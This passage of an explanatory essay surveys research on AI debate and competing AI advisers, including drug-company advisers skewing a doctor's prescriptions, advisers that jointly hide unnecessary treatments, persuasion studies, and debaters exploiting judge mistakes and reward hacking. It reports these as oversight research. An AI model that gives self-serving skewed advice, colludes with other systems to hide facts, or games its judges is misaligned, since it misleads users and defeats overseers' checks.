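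Arguing and judging were also different skills. Kimi K2 Thinking was one of the two strongest senders but the second-weakest receiver, while Gemini 3 Flash was the strongest receiver and one of the two weakest senders. No people took part, so the results are about AI judges rather than human ones.

### Advisers who are misaligned in different ways

Debate rewards one adviser for the other's loss, so their interests are exactly opposed. In practice, people consult AI advisers from companies whose interests differ but are not opposite. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025, revised 2026), Collina, Goel and colleagues asked when a user can still rely on several such advisers if none of them shares her aims.

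Their condition concerns payoffs. Let u be the user's payoff from an action, given the facts, and let U₁ to U_k be the payoffs of k advisers. The condition holds with error ε if there are weights w₁ to w_k, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|w₁U₁ + … + w_kU_k + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action and every possible state of the facts. In other words, some mixture of the advisers' interests nearly matches hers. She doesn't need to know the weights.

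Suppose a doctor has 100 patients, of whom 40 need drug A and 60 need drug B, and she can't tell which patients need which. Two AI advisers can, but each belongs to the maker of one of the drugs. The doctor scores 10 points for each patient who gets the right drug. Each adviser scores the same 10 points, plus 14 whenever she prescribes its maker's drug. Each adviser therefore scores more when its maker's drug goes to the wrong patient (14 points) than when the rival drug goes to the right one (10 points).

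| What the doctor learns | Patients given the right drug | Adviser A's points | Adviser B's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so she prescribes B to everyone | 60 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Adviser A's skewed advice | 60 | 1,720 | 880 |
| What each patient needs | 100 | 1,560 | 1,840 |

The second row shows what adviser A would choose if it had no rival. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, it recommends its drug for all 40 patients who need it and for 40 who don't, and the doctor follows the recommendations because half of those 80 patients need the drug.

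Either adviser can move her to the last row by telling her everything. Adviser A gains 960 points by doing so if she knows nothing, and adviser B gains 960 if she has only A's skewed advice. Every patient gets one drug or the other, so the bonuses always add up to 1,400 points. Apart from the bonuses, correcting a mistake adds 10 points to each adviser's score. The combined score is therefore highest when she makes no mistakes. Whenever she makes any, at least one adviser gains by telling her the truth, so in equilibrium she gets all 100 right.

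Here the average of the advisers' payoffs is the doctor's payoff plus 7, so ε is zero. The bonuses need not be equal, since weights of 5/12 and 7/12 would balance bonuses of 14 and 10 points. Collina and colleagues prove that when the match is imperfect, the user's expected payoff in any equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her, assuming that such an adviser could lead her to the best action.

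The advisers must also anticipate each other. If each acted as though it were the doctor's only source, A would send its skewed advice, B would say nothing, and she would stay at 60. Collina and colleagues show the same thing in an example with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The judge combines what both lawyers tell her and reaches the right verdict two thirds of the time. Two thirds of the defendants are guilty, so she would do as well by convicting everyone.

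### Where the assumption fails

The guarantee disappears if the advisers share an interest that the user lacks. Suppose 40 patients need A, 40 need B and 20 need neither, and leaving each of those 20 untreated is worth 10 points. Suppose also that each company earns 12 points whenever the doctor prescribes either drug, perhaps because they own a distributor together. If both advisers recommend A for ten of the 20 and B for the other ten, the doctor follows the advice, because four in five of the patients recommended for each drug need it.

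Neither adviser gains by exposing the unnecessary prescriptions, because a healthy patient is worth 10 points to an adviser if untreated, 12 on the rival's drug and 26 on its own. Hiding them is therefore an equilibrium, although telling the doctor everything is one too. The average of the advisers' payoffs now differs from the doctor's by at least 9.5 points whatever constant she adds, and any other weights make the gap larger. The theorem therefore allows her to do up to 19 points worse per patient than with an aligned adviser. Only 10 points per patient are at stake, so the bound gives her no protection. The same problem arose when the claimant and maker both wanted to hide an unlicensed trial.

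Collina and colleagues offer two reasons to expect the condition to hold. Developers may be commercial rivals, like the drug companies, or they may all try to serve the user's interests but err in different directions, so that their errors average out. The paper gives a formula for how many advisers would be enough. With two actions, two possible states and payoffs between 0 and 1, about 250 advisers with independent errors would bring ε below 0.1 with 95 per cent probability, and the user would then lose at most 0.2. There are far fewer major AI developers than that. Averaging also removes only errors that are not shared, so if every developer trains on ratings from people who like flattery, every adviser will flatter.

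They tested the assumption with AI systems. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini rated 1,000 moral scenarios under one prompt as the "human" and under 100 rewordings of that prompt as the advisers. The best weighted mixture of advisers had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single adviser. In a second test, the target was people's real average ratings of films, and the reduction was 71 to 75 per cent, depending on how they restricted the weights. A plain average did worse than the best single adviser on the films, so the gain depends on finding the right weights.

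In a third test, using American opinion surveys, mixtures of nine language models matched individual people's answers better than any single model did. These results support the claim that a mixture can be closer to a person than any of its parts. They support the theorem less strongly, because it requires the largest error over all actions and states to be small, while the tests measured the average error. Rewordings of one prompt also lack the commercial interests that make real advisers a concern.

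Collina and colleagues also calculated equilibria for small invented markets with up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in most cases adding a second adviser helped her significantly.

Two further versions of the theorem relax the assumptions about the user. In one, she tries all the advisers and then uses only the best. The 2ε guarantee then holds even if an aligned adviser could not lead her to the best action, because any adviser can get itself chosen by offering what an aligned one would. In the other, she reports her beliefs honestly in each round of conversation and sometimes picks an action slightly worse than the best. For a choice between two actions, the worst-case bound for this version is about 120 trillion rounds to bring her estimates within 0.1 of the truth with 95 per cent probability.

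Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylized. It assumes that advisers reach an equilibrium that may be very hard to compute, and that the user draws the right conclusions from everything she hears.

### What one misaligned adviser leaves the user

When the drug company's adviser had no rival, the doctor got 60 prescriptions right, the same as with no advice. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, worked out how much better a user could do with a single adviser of this kind. The user answers n yes-or-no questions and wants to get as many right as possible. The adviser knows all the answers and wants her to say yes as often as possible. It commits to a plan for what to reveal, and she knows the plan.

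Suppose she would get R₀ answers right on average without advice. Yachbes and Tardos prove that under any plan that is best for the adviser, she gets at most (n + R₀)/2 right. Since she can always get half the answers right by herself, the adviser can improve her score by at most 50 per cent. She may also gain nothing, because if the answers are independent of each other, she gets at most R₀ right, as in the prosecutor's case.

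The decision-maker can gain when the answers are linked, because a message that makes one yes plausible may rule out another. In their example with six questions, she would get 3.1 right without advice. If the adviser could treat each question separately, it could get 5.8 yeses on average, but the links reduce this to 5. The 0.8 yeses it loses become 0.8 more correct answers for her, which brings her to 3.9. Under the general formula she could get at most 4.55 right, while with an honest adviser she would get all six.

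Yachbes and Tardos leave the case of several advisers open. Their bounds also assume that the user reasons perfectly about an adviser whose plan she knows, which most people can't do with a chatbot.

### Whether people are skeptical enough

In a debate, the judge treats a step as sound if the opponent did not attack it, on the assumption that the opponent would have attacked a false step. The rules include this inference, as a burden of proof does in Shin's model, so the judge does not have to draw it herself. She still has to follow the rules when one side is more persuasive.

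Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive current AI systems are. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader and rated it again. Fifty-six elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. AI systems moved ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

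Forty-three of the debaters then studied how they had lost, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at a human's length and speed. Before that, the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began almost at once. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

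No opposing advocate took part in these conversations, so they resemble hearing the claimant without the maker. There was no right answer on the policy proposals, and the results do not show that the AI misled anyone. But they suggest that a person facing a single AI advocate cannot rely on her own resistance. Among people who at first opposed the proposal they discussed, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

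Training can make this worse. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, rewarded a small AI system for moving an AI listener's opinion towards a chosen position, whether or not the position was true. The system became significantly more persuasive, even with listeners it had not trained against. A debater is also rewarded for winning over the judge, and only its opponent makes false claims a losing strategy.

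Two studies have tested whether having an opposing adviser is enough to help human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues used ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing either both debaters or a single consultant. Their judges were 507 people across five experiments and, separately, weaker AI systems. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after hearing the arguments.

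| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before a single consultant | After a single consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| People, Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, Carro and colleagues | 84.9% | 90.4% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues | 85.3% | 79.0% | – | – |

In both experiments, people became more accurate with debate but not with a consultant. The gain in Carro and colleagues' experiment was large, but after three rounds of argument people were still only about eight points above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Weighted voting among several people, similar to something Irving and colleagues had suggested, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

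The results for AI judges were mixed. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 is not statistically significant, but most of the AI judges did not gain nearly as much as people did. In panels of identical AI judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the right minority was more confident. The pattern reversed when the panel mixed different systems. These results matter for training because developers would need far more verdicts than people can supply and would probably use AI judges for most of them.

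Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters to win. They cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another study, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than a standard method that uses AI feedback. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting flaws in how developers measure success.

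### Searching, and the alternative of one neutral AI

Dewatripont and Tirole's main argument for two advocates was that a single agent costs more to motivate. This doesn't apply to AI training, where the developer gives rewards as points that cost nothing. Their other result still applies because it holds for rewards of any size. When searches succeed often enough, no reward based on the decision makes a single agent look for evidence on both sides.

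Developers can often avoid the problem by rewarding something other than the decision. Suppose one program in five has a flaw, and a thorough review takes 5 points of computing and finds an existing flaw half the time. The judge can recognise a flaw that someone shows her but can't find one herself. The table compares three ways to reward a reviewer.

| What earns 100 points | Average score without searching | Average score after searching |
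|---|---|---|
| One neutral AI, for any report the judge accepts | 100 | 95 |
| One neutral AI, for each flaw the judge confirms | 0 | 5 |
| An opponent, for showing that the program is flawed | 0 | 5 |

The neutral AI in the first row learns to report that everything is fine, because the judge can't catch it. An opponent has a reason to search for flaws, but so does a neutral AI that earns points for confirmed ones. Tirole noted the same equivalence between one agent and two when an employer can pay for evidence. But a neutral AI working alone has no one to expose an invented flaw that fools the judge, while in a debate the program's defender gains by exposing it.

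The debate theorems assume that each system does all the work its best strategy requires, so they do not settle whether competing advocates or a neutral investigator informs a judge better. The experiments do not settle it either, because the usual consultant argues for an answer the experimenters assigned and so is not neutral. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges do worse under consultancy than under debate when that answer is wrong half the time. With human consultants, many of the judges' mistakes came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. These experiments show that two advocates are better than one, as the models of opposed parties predict for a judge who is not skeptical enough.

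*Confirmation bias* (2025) studies open consultancy, a fairer alternative in which the AI chooses which answer to argue for. It also reports a 2024 finding that judges agree more often with stronger consultants, which makes the judges less accurate when consultants are assigned an answer. If the adviser instead argued for the answer it believed, the same deference would make judges more accurate as the adviser improved, provided it had no reason to mislead them.
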